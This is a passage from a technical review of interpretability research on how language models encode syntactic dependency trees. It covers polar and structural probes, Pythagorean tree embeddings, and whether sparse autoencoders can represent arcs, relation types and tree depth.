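The indicator is 1 if the arcs have the same relation type and 0 otherwise. Two vectors have a cosine of 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so training pushes all subject arcs towards one direction and all object arcs towards another at right angles to it. For this to work, the subtraction must use the same order for every arc, for example always head minus dependent.

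After training, Diego-Simón and colleagues add up the mapped difference vectors of each relation type to get its prototype vector. To label a new arc, they compute the cosine between its mapped difference vector and each prototype, and choose the relation whose cosine has the largest absolute value. The sign of that cosine identifies the head.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prototype for subjects is (1, 0) and the prototype for objects is (0, 1). In *The cat chases the mouse*, the mapped difference *chases* minus *cat* might be (0.9, 0.1). Its cosine is 0.99 with the subject prototype and 0.11 with the object prototype, so the probe labels the arc as a subject arc. Subtracting in the other order would give cosines of −0.99 and −0.11. The label would be the same, and the negative sign would show that the subtracted word, *chases*, is the head. In *The mouse chases the cat*, the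 difference *chases* minus *cat* should lie close to (0, 1).

The full training objective adds the structural probe's loss to the angular one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_S + \lambda \mathcal{L}_A, \qquad \lambda = 10.$$

The structural term covers every pair of words in a sentence, while the angular term covers only pairs joined by an arc. They can conflict, because two successive arcs with the same direction put their end points at squared distance 4, although the tree distance is 2.

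### Scores for labels and whole trees

The training and test sentences came from the English Web Treebank, which has roughly 255,000 words annotated by hand with Universal Dependencies. Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how well direction distinguishes relation types by computing the area under the curve (AUC) on 10,000 test arcs. The AUC here is the probability that two arcs of the same type have a higher cosine similarity than two arcs of different types, so chance is 50%.

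| Difference vectors | AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| Polar probe | 95 |
| Raw activations, no probe | 80 |
| Structural probe | 74 |
| Polar probe on a randomly initialised model | 50 |

Raw activations already score 80%. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest this is because activations cluster by part of speech. A determiner arc always subtracts a determiner, usually from a noun, and a subject arc usually subtracts a noun from a verb. The two arcs would therefore point in different directions even if the model didn't represent the relations themselves.

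The structural probe scores lower than the raw activations, presumably because it is trained to predict distances and discards some of the information about arc type. This can be consistent with the clear clusters that Chi and colleagues found, because a t-SNE plot mainly shows near neighbours, while AUC compares arcs that may be far apart. If one relation forms several clusters, as determiners did in multilingual BERT, the plot can show clear clusters even when the AUC is mediocre.

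The labelled attachment score (LAS) is a stricter test because it counts an arc only if the word pair, the head and the relation type are all correct. At layer 16, the best layer in all three models, the polar probe reached an LAS of 70.2% on BERT-large, 62.9% on Llama-2-7B and 60.6% on Mistral-7B. The much smaller BERT-large may do better because it reads the whole sentence. On Llama-2-7B, the polar and structural probes had about the same UUAS, so adding the angular loss did not reduce the share of arcs found.

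The polar probe worked best with 128 dimensions, far fewer than the activations have. That number partly reflects the probe's encoding, which gives each relation its own direction at right angles to all the others and so needs at least as many dimensions as there are relations. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that even two dimensions could separate many relation types if a slightly non-linear method read the angles. The result therefore indicates how many dimensions this probe needs, and the model itself might use fewer.

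They also tested whether the code stays the same when a sentence gets more complex, using 100 sentences built on this pattern:

- *The book fascinates my teacher.*
- *The book that the boy reads fascinates my teacher.*
- *The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher.*

In a two-dimensional projection, the words of the main clause had almost the same arrangement in all three versions. This is encouraging because a code tied to absolute word position would have shifted *fascinates* and *teacher* when the relative clause moved them later in the sentence. The probe also identified relation types reliably inside and outside the main clause, although its most frequent predicted trees contained some errors. But the evidence is mostly visual and concerns one sentence pattern in English.

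### What the random-model control leaves open

The angular loss pushes different relations towards right angles, so finding them at right angles after training is not evidence about the model. The random-model control partly addresses this problem. If the matrix could impose a direction for each relation on any set of high-dimensional vectors, it would have done so for the untrained model too. It stayed at chance there, so the result depends on information from the trained model.

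The control doesn't show that the model itself keeps the relations at right angles. Suppose that subject arcs point along (1, 0) in the model's activations and object arcs along (0.87, 0.5), only 30° away. The matrix

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1.73 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

maps the first to (1, 0) and the second to approximately (0, 1). Any set of linearly independent directions can be straightened in this way. More generally, if a linear classifier outputs a 1 for the correct relation and 0 for all the others, its weight matrix already minimises the angular loss. An AUC of 95% is therefore strong evidence that one can read relation types linearly from difference vectors. It says little about the angles between them in the model.

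The control also does not rule out the part-of-speech explanation. A randomly initialised model lacks part-of-speech clusters as well as any syntactic code, because one noun's vector is no more similar to another noun's than to a verb's. A model with trained word vectors and random attention layers, as in Chi and colleagues' baseline, would be a more informative comparison.

Subjects and objects are a harder case. Both usually link a noun to a verb, so part of speech can't separate them, but word order often can, because English subjects normally come before the verb and objects after it. The oblique modifiers in multilingual BERT suggest that position affects the direction of difference vectors. A convincing test would use sentences such as *Which mouse did the cat chase?*, where the object comes before the verb. The average AUC doesn't isolate such cases.

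The polar probe finds directions in the difference between two words' activations, whereas an SAE reconstructs one activation at a time. A dictionary latent for "object" would need the relation to be present in a single word's activation, which the polar probe does not test.

### Word distance and intervening nouns

The 2025 study by Diego-Simón and colleagues, which found that accuracy falls with tree depth, tested both the polar probe and the structural probe. Word distance affects accuracy at least as much as depth does. In sentences such as *The mouse quickly and silently moves*, adverbs separate the subject from the verb without adding another noun. A distance of three words lowered recovery of the subject–verb arc by about 40 percentage points. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's, perhaps because the relation labels made it rely less on words being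 close together.

These tests scored only whether the spanning tree contained the arc, not its label or direction. So they show where the probes fail to find arcs, but they don't show whether the polar probe would label the difficult arcs correctly.

Sentences with several embedded clauses help to separate the effects of word distance and depth. In *The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves*, the innermost subject and verb (*fox* and *protects*) are deepest in the tree but next to each other, while the outermost pair (*mouse* and *moves*) is farthest apart. The innermost arcs had the highest accuracy, so word distance can outweigh the effect of depth seen when the subject–verb distance is constant.

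The polar probe's most surprising failure involves a single prepositional phrase. In *The mouse by the cat moves*, the verb should attach to *mouse*, but *cat* is next to the verb. The probe tended to attach the verb to both nouns, and wrong parses outnumbered correct ones. A spanning tree cannot contain a loop, so attaching the verb to both nouns rules out the true arc between them. The probe also did worse on the arc between the preposition and its noun. The problem was milder for BERT-large than for the decoders.

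Diego-Simón and colleagues then varied the grammatical number of the intervening noun. The probe did worse when this noun matched the subject in number, as in *the mouse by the cat*, than when one was singular and the other plural. In next-word prediction, by contrast, a matching noun raises the probability that language models assign to the correct verb form. The probe also made more errors when the verb did not agree with its subject. People make similar errors with long-distance agreement, but they have little trouble with sentences this simple.

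The study suggests several possible causes. Most arcs in the training data join neighbouring words, which biases the probe towards short arcs. The model might also store syntax non-linearly, or it might not represent these structures accurately. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. The bias from training data seems the easiest to test, since one could train the same probe on data with more long arcs. Diego-Simón and colleagues propose training on controlled sentences for this reason.

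### Recovery relation by relation

An average over all arcs also hides large differences between relations. In their 2026 study of distance probes, Vigneaux and colleagues computed the share of arcs the probes recovered for each of 42 relations in the Penn Treebank. The probes had no access to the relation labels, so this share measures how easily they find each type of arc, not how well they identify its type.

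| Recovery in BERT-base | Examples |
|---|---|
| High | fixed expressions such as *as well as*; passive auxiliaries |
| Upper middle | adjectives; forms of *be* that link a subject to a description |
| Lower middle | relative clauses; coordinated words |
| Low | adverbial clauses; loosely attached clauses, as in *I learned my lesson: don't forget to set the timer* |

Objects tend to score higher than subjects. Frequency does not explain the ranking, because the development data contain similar numbers of arcs to adverbial clauses (293) and passive auxiliaries (286), yet the auxiliaries rank near the top and the adverbial clauses at the bottom.

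Vigneaux and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the recovery rate of a relation from the word distances of its arcs and the diversity of its heads:

$$\text{recovery} \approx 1.045 - 0.252\,\mu + 0.163\,\sigma - 0.082\,H.$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of word distance, and *H* is the measure of head diversity from the previous section, in bits. The equation accounts for 74% of the variation between relations in BERT-base. Doubling a relation's word distances, with nothing else changed, lowers the predicted recovery rate by about 17 percentage points. At the same μ, relations with a larger σ are recovered better, probably because they have more short arcs. The diversity of the dependents had no comparable effect.

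Distance affects some relations more than others. For negation and auxiliaries, recovery falls almost exactly linearly with the logarithm of distance. For complement clauses, as in *I think he needs cookies*, it hardly falls, although a tenth of these arcs span 17 words or more. A probe that only linked nearby words could not produce this pattern, so for at least one relation the model seems to provide information even over long distances.

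For the model pretrained on shuffled words, the same three predictors explain only about 20% of the variation, and the effect of mean distance nearly disappears. The treebank and the scoring method alone therefore do not explain the pattern in ordinary models. Fixed expressions also drop from the top of the ranking to near the bottom, so Vigneaux and colleagues suggest that models learn some of the best-recovered relations by detecting short word sequences.

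### Semantic graphs

*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) extended the method from parse trees to relations that a text describes. Its synthetic texts cover five domains: the order of mathematical variables, objects on a grid, interactions between people, family trees and metro maps. A description might begin *The ball is left of the plane. The ball is below the shirt.* The entities form a graph. The distance between two entities should reflect how closely they are connected, and the direction should reflect the type of relation.

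The design removes word distance as a confound, which affects the syntactic probes. Related entities tend to occur close together in a description, so each text ends with a list of all the entities in a fixed order, and the probe uses only the activations from that list. The order of the statements and the wording of each relation (*left of* or *right of*) are random. Word distance therefore gives almost no information about the graph.

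The probes worked best in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B. On graphs outside the training data, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances reached about 0.80. For relation types, the correlation between predicted and true values was about 0.50 to 0.70, depending on the domain. Both correlations were close to zero in a randomly initialised model. Probes of rank about 32 achieved most of this performance.

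Performance fell as the number of entities grew. For metro maps and interactions between people, adding two entities cut the score for relation type by more than half. Rewording the relations had only a modest effect. New entity names lowered the scores considerably, but the scores stayed well above the random baseline. The code the probe finds is therefore partly general and partly tied to particular words, much like the arcs whose recovery depends on how diverse their heads are.

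Diego-Simón and colleagues also intervened on the model by mapping a relation's prototype back into activation space and adding it to the activation of the entity that correctly answered a question about the graph. In the middle layers, this raised the probability of the correct answer, and subtracting the prototype lowered it. The probe's directions therefore influence the model's output in this experiment, but it tested relations described in text, not grammatical ones.

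The method is limited to graphs that fit into flat space with one fixed direction per relation type. Metro maps do not fit because the number of stops between two stations need not behave like a straight-line distance. Family trees do not fit because adding vectors gives the same result in either order, so a father's mother and a mother's father would land on the same point. In such cases, the probe can be accurate only for small neighbourhoods of the graph.

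Fixed directions would cause the same kind of collision in a dependency tree. Relative to the main verb, the verb of an adverbial clause inside a complement clause would occupy the same point as the verb of a complement clause inside an adverbial clause. A polar code can therefore label individual arcs correctly and still give two different paths the same end point.

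## A tree written as distances and as a sparse code

A polar code gives all subject arcs the same direction, which makes some distances wrong. The distances are exactly right if every arc in a sentence has its own direction. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) used this construction to explain why squared distances suit trees. The construction is also a sparse code.

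### One direction for each arc

Take a sentence of *n* words and give each of its *n* − 1 arcs a vector *a*ₖ of length 1, at right angles to all the others. Put the root at the zero vector. Every other word goes where its head is, plus the vector of the arc between them. Word *i* therefore lands on the sum of the arcs that lead to it from the root:

$$x_i = \sum_{k \in P(i)} a_k,$$

where *P*(*i*) is the set of those arcs.

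Depth follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The squared length of a sum of perpendicular unit vectors is the number of vectors in it, and *P*(*i*) contains as many arcs as the word is deep, so

$$\lVert x_i \rVert^2 = \text{depth}(i).$$

For distance, subtract *x*ⱼ from *x*ᵢ. The arcs on both paths cancel. What remains is the arcs from the word where the two paths part down to *i*, with a plus sign, and those down to *j*, with a minus sign. Together they are exactly the path between *i* and *j* in the tree. Signs make no difference to the squared length, so

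$$\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 = \text{distance}(i,j).$$

Coenen and colleagues call a placement with this distance property a Pythagorean embedding. All Pythagorean embeddings of a tree have the same shape, because two sets of points with the same mutual distances can differ only by a shift, a rotation or a reflection. So if a structural probe fitted a sentence perfectly, the mapped arcs would be at right angles. A perfect fit also needs *n* − 1 dimensions, which is 49 for a sentence of 50 words. Hewitt and Manning's probes stopped improving at 64 to 128 rows, which would be enough for a sentence of that length.

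In *The old red car stopped*, the root is *stopped*, *car* is its subject, and the other three words depend on *car*. With the four arc vectors as axes, the words have these codes:

| Word | stopped–car | car–The | car–old | car–red | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| old | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

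A word's depth is the number of active entries in its code. The distance between two words is the number of entries in which their codes differ: one for *car* and *old*, two for *old* and *red*, two for *The* and *stopped*. An SAE could output these codes directly, since they contain no negative numbers and many zeros. Its dictionary would hold the four arc vectors. A geometry of distances and a set of sparse directions can therefore describe the same vectors, at least within one sentence.

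### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning left open why squared distances fit better than plain ones. The example sentence shows the problem with plain distances. *The* and *old* should each be at distance 1 from *car* and at distance 2 from each other, which is possible only if *car* is the midpoint of a straight line between them. By the same reasoning, *car* must also be the midpoint between *The* and *red*. But then *old* and *red* are the same point, although they should be 2 apart. The same problem arises for any word with three or more neighbours in the tree, so plain distances can match a tree exactly only if it is an unbranched chain.

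Powers between 1 and 2 also fail once a head has enough dependents. Coenen and colleagues prove this from the fact that among any *k* unit vectors, at least one pair has a squared distance of no more than 2 + 2/(*k* − 1). This bound rules out the power 1.5 once a head has five dependents. Powers above 2 are possible in principle, but Coenen and colleagues know of no simple description of the resulting shapes.

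The arcs need not be exactly at right angles, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are close enough to preserve the tree's distances approximately. If each arc gets a random vector with an expected squared length of 1 in *d* dimensions, the squared distance between words *m* arcs apart averages *m*, with a standard deviation of *m*√(2/*d*). For words four arcs apart, the standard deviation is about 0.18 in 1,024 dimensions and 0.71 in 64. A model could build such a tree from local information, since each word needs only its head's position and a new vector.

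The arcs in BERT's trees vary in length. When Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's probe to layer 16 of BERT-large, the average squared length of an arc ranged from about 1.2, for adverbial clauses and verb particles, to about 2.5, for fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries. The construction still works with unequal lengths. If arc *k* has the vector √*w*ₖ *a*ₖ, the squared distance between two words is the sum of the weights *w*ₖ along the path between them. Coenen and colleagues think the differences suggest that BERT's representation has a quantitative side that dependency grammar lacks. They may be right, but word distance or other non-syntactic properties could produce the same pattern.

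### Rotations that a probe cannot detect

Suppose that a matrix *B* fits the parse trees well, and let *Q* be any rotation of its output. Since *Q*ᵀ*Q* is the identity,

$$\lVert QB(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2 = (h_i-h_j)^\top B^\top Q^\top Q B (h_i-h_j) = \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2.$$

So *QB* fits exactly as well as *B*. The distances depend on *B* only through *B*ᵀ*B*, and so do the squared lengths that the depth probe uses. Here is what one such rotation does to the example:

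$$Q = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Word | Code on the arc axes | Code on the rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| stopped | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| car | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (½, ½, ½, ½) |
| The | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| old | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| red | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |

All ten distances and five squared lengths are the same as before, but the axes have different meanings. The first axis now holds half of each word's depth, and *car* has four active entries although it is at depth 1. Even a perfect probe would fit equally well if the dictionary had a latent for each arc, if it had one latent for depth and several for the remaining differences, or if every direction mixed several arcs.

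The sparsity penalty of an SAE does depend on the axes. The entries of the five codes add up to 7 on the arc axes and 8 on the rotated ones, so an L1 penalty would slightly favour the arc axes here. A distance that sums absolute differences instead of squared ones would also depend on the axes. By that measure, *car* and *old* are 1 apart on the arc axes and 2 apart on the rotated ones.

In *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020) wrote the probe's matrix as *B* = *UDV*ᵀ, which is possible for any matrix. *V*ᵀ rotates the activation, *D* scales it along each axis, and *U* rotates the result. The final rotation doesn't change distances, so they trained only *V*ᵀ and the scalings in *D*. On BERT-large, their probe reached a distance correlation of 0.842, against 0.843 for the ordinary one. Scaling BERT's own coordinates without rotating them gave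 only 0.513, further evidence that single neurons are poor axes for syntax.

The distances determine *V*, except where several scalings are equal. Even so, *V* may not provide the preferred axes that *U* lacks, because its axes are ordered by how strongly the probe stretches them over the whole treebank, and there is no particular reason for an arc or a relation to lie along one of them. In the ideal example all four scalings are equal, so *V* is as arbitrary as *U*.

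The scalings give some information about depth and distance because a penalty can push most of them to zero. The depth correlation fell only from 0.858 with 137 dimensions to 0.822 with one. The distance correlation fell from 0.842 with 189 dimensions to 0.784 with 21 and 0.746 with 14. This is roughly what the example sentence suggests, since one axis can hold depth but exact distances need a dimension for every arc. Still, the 0.822 is not all due to syntax, since Hewitt and Manning's untrained baseline reached 0.75 on another treebank with no restriction on rank.

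Limisiewicz and Mareček trained one rotation for several tasks at once. The probe selected 62 dimensions for depth, and 48 of them were among the 126 it selected for distance. In the ideal embedding, the same vectors give both depth and distance, so we would hope to see a large overlap.

### Directions that keep their meaning

The construction so far covers a single sentence, but a dictionary must work for all sentences. A latent is interpretable only if its direction means the same thing in every sentence.

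A model could use new directions to represent the arcs of each sentence. The calculation for random vectors shows that the structural probe would still fit reasonably well, because it only needs the directions within a sentence to be at right angles. But "the third arc of this sentence" is not a recurring property, so a latent representing it would not be useful in an SAE. Multilingual BERT does not seem to work this way, since Chi and colleagues found that arcs with the same relation cluster together across sentences and languages.

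The opposite choice is one direction per relation type, as the polar probe assumes. Each word's code then counts how often each relation occurs on its path from the root. If *c*ᵣ(*i*) is the count of relation *r* for word *i*, the squared distance becomes

$$\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 = \sum_r \big(c_r(i)-c_r(j)\big)^2.$$

*Old* and *red* both have one subject arc and one adjective arc above them, so they get the same code, and their distance is 0 instead of 2. A spanning tree would link them to each other first and then miss one of the two arcs to *car*. For stacked modifiers, the distance is too large. In *the door of the house of the mayor*, *house* modifies *door* and *mayor* modifies *house* through the same relation. The count for that relation is 2 higher for *mayor* than for *door*, which gives a squared distance of 4 instead of 2. In a chain of *k* such modifiers, the squared distance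 between the ends is *k*² instead of *k*.

These two extremes are the ends of a continuous range. If two arc vectors of length 1 have cosine *c*, the squared distance is 2 − 2*c* between two dependents of one head and 2 + 2*c* between the ends of a two-arc chain. At *c* = 0.5, these squared distances are 1 and 3. Both equal the tree distance of 2 only at *c* = 0, whereas a single reusable direction needs *c* near 1.

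This is a problem only for arcs in the same sentence. Two adjective arcs in different sentences can point in the same direction without distorting any distance. A dictionary could therefore reuse its directions if something besides the relation distinguished the arcs within each sentence. The finer clusters in multilingual BERT don't make the distinctions this requires. They separate definite articles from demonstratives, but a noun seldom has both, so this does little for the distances. They also put *old* and *red* in the same cluster, adjectives before the noun, even though both can modify the same noun.

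Giving each pair of relation and dependent word its own direction would separate *old* from *red*. Only repeated words, as in *a very, very old car*, would still be indistinguishable. The dictionary would be large, since 37 relations and 50,000 words allow 1.85 million pairs, though most of them never occur. It would also have no latent for "adjective modifier" in general. The difference vectors do contain information about word identity. In Chi and colleagues' control with random attention layers, the clusters at the edge of the plot mostly belonged to single words, such as *for* and its French counterpart *pour*.

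### One activation, two words

Arcs are also difficult for an SAE because an arc joins two tokens, while an SAE reconstructs one token's activation at a time. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) points out that Temporal SAEs still learn to reconstruct individual token states, although their training includes an extra term that makes the codes of neighbouring tokens more similar.

In the ideal code, a word's entries show which arcs are above it but not which words those arcs connect. To find the head of *old*, one has to search the sentence for a word whose code is the same except for one missing entry. Each arc has its own latent, which is active on every word below the arc. The latent for stopped–car, for example, is active on all of *The old red car*. A researcher looking for a subject latent would probably expect it to be active only on *car* and might dismiss this one as unspecific.

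A latent that is active only on the subject noun belongs to a different code. Suppose *car* activates a subject latent, *old* activates an adjective latent and *stopped* activates nothing. Then *car* and *old* are 2 apart instead of their tree distance of 1, and *stopped* and *old* are 1 apart instead of 2. Such role latents on the dependent could be very useful, but they would not explain why the structural probe works.

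Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, trained a dictionary that contains directions of roughly this kind. They used models that produce sentence embeddings, 20,000 sentences from the Brown corpus of American English, and labels from an automatic parser. For the model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, their best dictionary had only 64 directions:

| Most common relation | Its share | Top words |
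|---|---|---|
| adjective modifier | 92% | technical, major, cool |
| root | 80% | rigged, sent, set |
| compound | 79% | job, characteristic, reference |
| numeral modifier | 63% | 400, 1500, 1801 |
| subject | 61% | they, him, wife |

Tehenan and colleagues used a training loss that included predicting parts of speech and relation labels, so we can't tell from the table what an SAE would learn without labels. Parts of speech could also explain most of the table's results. Nearly all adjectives before a noun are adjective modifiers, and a direction for numerals would look like one for numeral modifiers. The subject direction is the most interesting, because part of speech does not separate subjects from objects. But it is also the least pure, and one of its top words is *him*, which is normally an object form.

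Even a latent that was active on every subject and on no other word would not identify each subject's head, the verb it depends on. This hardly matters when the sentence has only one verb, but in *The cat believes that the fox expects rain*, the latent would be active on *cat* and *fox* without indicating which is the subject of *believes* and which is the subject of *expects*.

### Binding a word to its role

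A sum of features does not record their order, so if the activation for *chases* were just the sum of a cat feature and a mouse feature, it would be the same in *The cat chases the mouse* and *The mouse chases the cat*. Starting from this limitation, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) argue in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* that understanding a network requires knowing how it combines features into relations, as well as finding the feature directions. They also review the mechanisms that others have proposed for combining them.

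In the simplest mechanism, each part passes through its own matrix before the addition. For the verb *chases*, this would give

$$r = h_{\text{chases}} + A_{\text{subj}}\,h_{\text{cat}} + A_{\text{obj}}\,h_{\text{mouse}}.$$

Swapping the nouns now changes the result. Attention layers do something similar, because each head multiplies the information it copies from another token by a matrix specific to that head. Wattenberg and Viégas caution that the match is loose, because real layers include non-linear steps, the matrices have low rank, and nothing guarantees that their outputs stay separate.

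Wattenberg and Viégas then work out what a dictionary would contain. If *x* and *y* are sparse sums of the same *m* feature directions *v*ᵢ, and *A* is a random matrix, the vectors *Av*ᵢ will be nearly at right angles to the *v*ᵢ. So *x* + *Ay* is a sparse sum over 2*m* directions, and an SAE will probably learn all of them. They call the second copy of a feature its echo. In the syntactic case, *cat* would have one latent for the word itself, one for cat as subject and one for cat as object. An SAE could then represent an arc in the verb's activation alone, with latents for pairs of role and word but none for the role itself. Echoes would be recognisable if one linear map took many latents to their partners.

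Matrices can also encode whole trees. If a node with children *c*₁ and *c*₂ gets the vector *M*₁*c*₁ + *M*₂*c*₂, and the same rule applies at every level, each node has its own sequence of matrices. Order matters because *M*₁*M*₂ generally differs from *M*₂*M*₁, so this code avoids the collision in the polar code, where two relations lead to the same point in either order. But the number of echoes grows rapidly with depth. A feature could appear in eight different directions three levels down, and in 15 across the top four levels. Many of these directions would rarely occur in an SAE's training data, so the SAE may never learn them.

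Echoes could also complicate steering, where researchers change a model's output by adding or removing a direction. A linear probe may find one echo of a feature while the output depends more on another, so the direction that best predicts the feature may not be the best one for steering.

Wattenberg and Viégas call all of this conjectural and often idealised. Experiments on small models trained on artificial tasks show that transformers can learn at least some of the mechanisms. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* describes a two-layer, attention-only transformer that looks up facts about entities. Its first layer writes an address for each fact, and the sum of an entity part and a relation part accounts for 99.8% of the variance in these addresses. Linear probes decode the addresses with 100% accuracy, and swapping the addresses changes the model's answer.

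*Order by Scale* reports that another small model marks the order of two items by the relative strength of their features, with no separate direction for order. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* trained SAEs on the same kind of model and found latents whose values, not just whether they were active, corresponded to different orders. A search for syntactic latents that records only whether each latent is active could miss a code like this. However, neither model processed natural sentences, and the order of two items is much simpler than a parse.

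### Identifiers and attention

Transformers may also link words by reference. Wattenberg and Viégas describe evidence for identifier vectors, where two tokens are linked if a certain low-rank map sends them to nearly the same point. The identifiers in any one text could be effectively random, as long as different ones are far apart. Dictionary learning might then find nothing, because no identifier has a meaning outside its text.

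Wattenberg and Viégas wonder whether the structural probe's space contains such identifiers. One could remove the direction for "adjective modifies noun" from the adjective's vector and see whether the result matches the noun's. In the example sentence they match exactly, since removing the car–old entry from the code of *old* leaves the code of *car*. If all adjective arcs shared one direction, removing it from either *old* or *red* would give *car*, but *old* and *red* would be at the same point. Such a code would combine a relation direction that a dictionary could learn with a position that is only meaningful within the sentence.

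The link might be in the attention weights rather than the activations. An attention head computes a weight for every ordered pair of tokens, which is the right format for an arc. Coenen and colleagues collected the weights from all heads and layers of BERT-base for each pair of words and trained linear classifiers on them. One classifier predicted whether two words were linked, with 85.8% accuracy compared with 50% by chance. Another predicted which of 30 relation types connected linked words, with 71.9% accuracy compared with about 12% for always choosing the most frequent type.

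The second classifier found 97% of the arcs from prepositions to their objects and 95% of those to determiners, but only 14% of those to passive subjects and 8% of those to adverbial clauses. Attention often follows simple patterns such as "the previous word", and a classifier that knew only the words' relative positions might also do well on determiners. Coenen and colleagues did not compare against one. The experiment does show that attention contains information about arcs, which an SAE on the activations does not cover. Such an SAE could detect a link only after an attention layer had written it into one of the two words' activations.

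### Dictionaries trained on differences

Syntactic relations seem to lie in the differences between tokens, so Wattenberg and Viégas propose training dictionaries on these differences. They hope the resulting latents would be interpretable as relations, in syntax and perhaps elsewhere.

In the ideal code, a word at depth 10 has ten active entries, and its head has nine of the same ones. The difference between their codes has one active entry, which represents the arc between them. Differences along arcs are therefore much sparser than the codes themselves, and this advantage grows with depth.

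Without a parser, though, one does not know which pairs of words to subtract. A sentence of 20 words has 190 pairs, of which 19 are arcs, and the difference between words *m* arcs apart mixes *m* arc vectors. One could use only pairs of neighbouring words, about half of which are linked in the Penn Treebank, but the dictionary's training data would then contain no long arcs. Pairs with a high attention weight might work better.

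The other information in the activations is a bigger obstacle. If two activations are sums of features, their difference is a sum of the same features with plus and minus signs. Features that both words share cancel, but the meanings of *car* and *old* do not. An SAE trained on these differences might relearn the ordinary dictionary with two latents for each feature, one per sign, because latents cannot be negative. Mapping the differences through a structural probe first, as Chi and colleagues did, should remove much of the word meaning, but it would again require parsed sentences. The relation clusters they found appeared in t-SNE plots, while a linear projection of the same vectors onto two dimensions showed no clear pattern. That projection is not evidence for a separate direction for each relation, though two dimensions are too few to rule this out.

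No one seems to have published an attempt to train a dictionary on token differences. Such an attempt will need to rule out part of speech as the explanation, as with the polar probe. In *The old car passed a red bus*, a latent for adjective modifiers should be active for *car* minus *old* and inactive for *car* minus *red*, even though both pairs consist of a noun and an adjective.

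## What a sparsity objective does with depth and other graded structure

Tree depth should be easier for an SAE to represent than an arc, because depth is a property of a single word and an arc joins two. But sparsity objectives suit properties that most tokens lack, such as being the name of a city, while every word has a depth, and depth comes in degrees. How a dictionary represents depth depends largely on how the model arranges the depth values in its activations.

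### Three layouts for nine depths

Take words with depths from 0 to 8, make each depth equally frequent, and ignore everything else in the activations.

Suppose the model places the depths at equal steps along a straight line, so that a word at depth *t* has the vector *tu*, where *u* has length 1. One latent with direction *u* and value *t* reproduces every word's vector exactly. It is active at every depth except 0, and its mean activation over the nine depths is 4. Splitting *t* among several latents with the same direction doesn't lower the total activation, because their values still have to add up to *t*.

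This calculation assumes that the decoder's constant term *b*<sub>pre</sub> is at depth 0, but training can move it. With the constant at depth 4, two latents with opposite directions cover the line, one for depths 5 to 8 and the other for depths 0 to 3. The mean total activation drops from 4 to 20/9, or about 2.2. An L1 penalty is therefore lower for the opposed pair, but a limit on the number of active latents gives the pair no advantage, since eight words in nine activate exactly one latent either way.

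Now suppose that each depth has its own direction, at right angles to all the others. One latent per depth is then the sparsest code. Every word activates a single latent with value 1, and no code for a vector of length 1 can have fewer active latents or a smaller total activation. Each latent is a local detector, active at only one depth.

If depth is a squared norm, as in the ideal embedding of the previous section, no latent represents depth, which can be read only from the number of active arc latents. A sparsity objective can make this count wrong. In *The old red car stopped*, the word *The* activates two arc latents with a total activation of 2. A single latent pointing along the sum of the two arcs would need an activation of only √2 ≈ 1.41. If such a path is common, the SAE can lower its loss by using one latent for the whole path. *The* then has only one active latent, although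 its depth is 2.

| Layout | Code | Mean number of active latents | Mean total activation | Where depth appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, constant at depth 0 | one dense latent | 0.89 | 4 | the latent's value |
| Straight line, constant at depth 4 | two opposed latents | 0.89 | 2.2 | which latent is active, and its value |
| A direction for each depth | nine local detectors | 1 | 1 | which latent is active |
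| Squared norm | one latent per arc | 4 | 4 | the number of active latents |

Only the two rows for the straight line have comparable totals, because the other layouts use vectors of different lengths.

### How an SAE can explain 90% of the variance and lose the syntax

An SAE's share of explained variance is a poor measure of how well it reconstructs any particular small subspace. In a hypothetical case, the activations have 100 units of variance, and a syntactic subspace holds 2 of them. An SAE would explain 90% of the variance if it ignored this subspace and recovered 90 of the other 98 units, or if it recovered both syntactic units and 88 of the others.

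Real SAEs leave enough variance unexplained for this to happen. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* lists 25 SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B, and 24 of them explain between 84% and 89% of the variance. The remaining 11–16% is more than five times the variance in the hypothetical syntactic subspace.

Whether training actually drops the subspace depends on what it costs to keep. Under an L1 penalty, the best value for a latent that has to cover a length *v* minimises (*v* − *z*)² + λ*z*, which gives

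$$z = \max(v - \lambda/2,\; 0).$$

If a component is shorter than λ/2, the sparsity penalty for giving it a latent exceeds the reduction in error. Suppose λ is 1 and the depths lie on a line with steps of 0.1. With the constant at depth 4, every word is within 0.4 of it, so the solution with the lowest loss has no depth latent. Leaving depth out adds an average squared error of 0.067, which is 2% of the variance if the total is 3.3. Depth would still be perfectly readable in the original activations.

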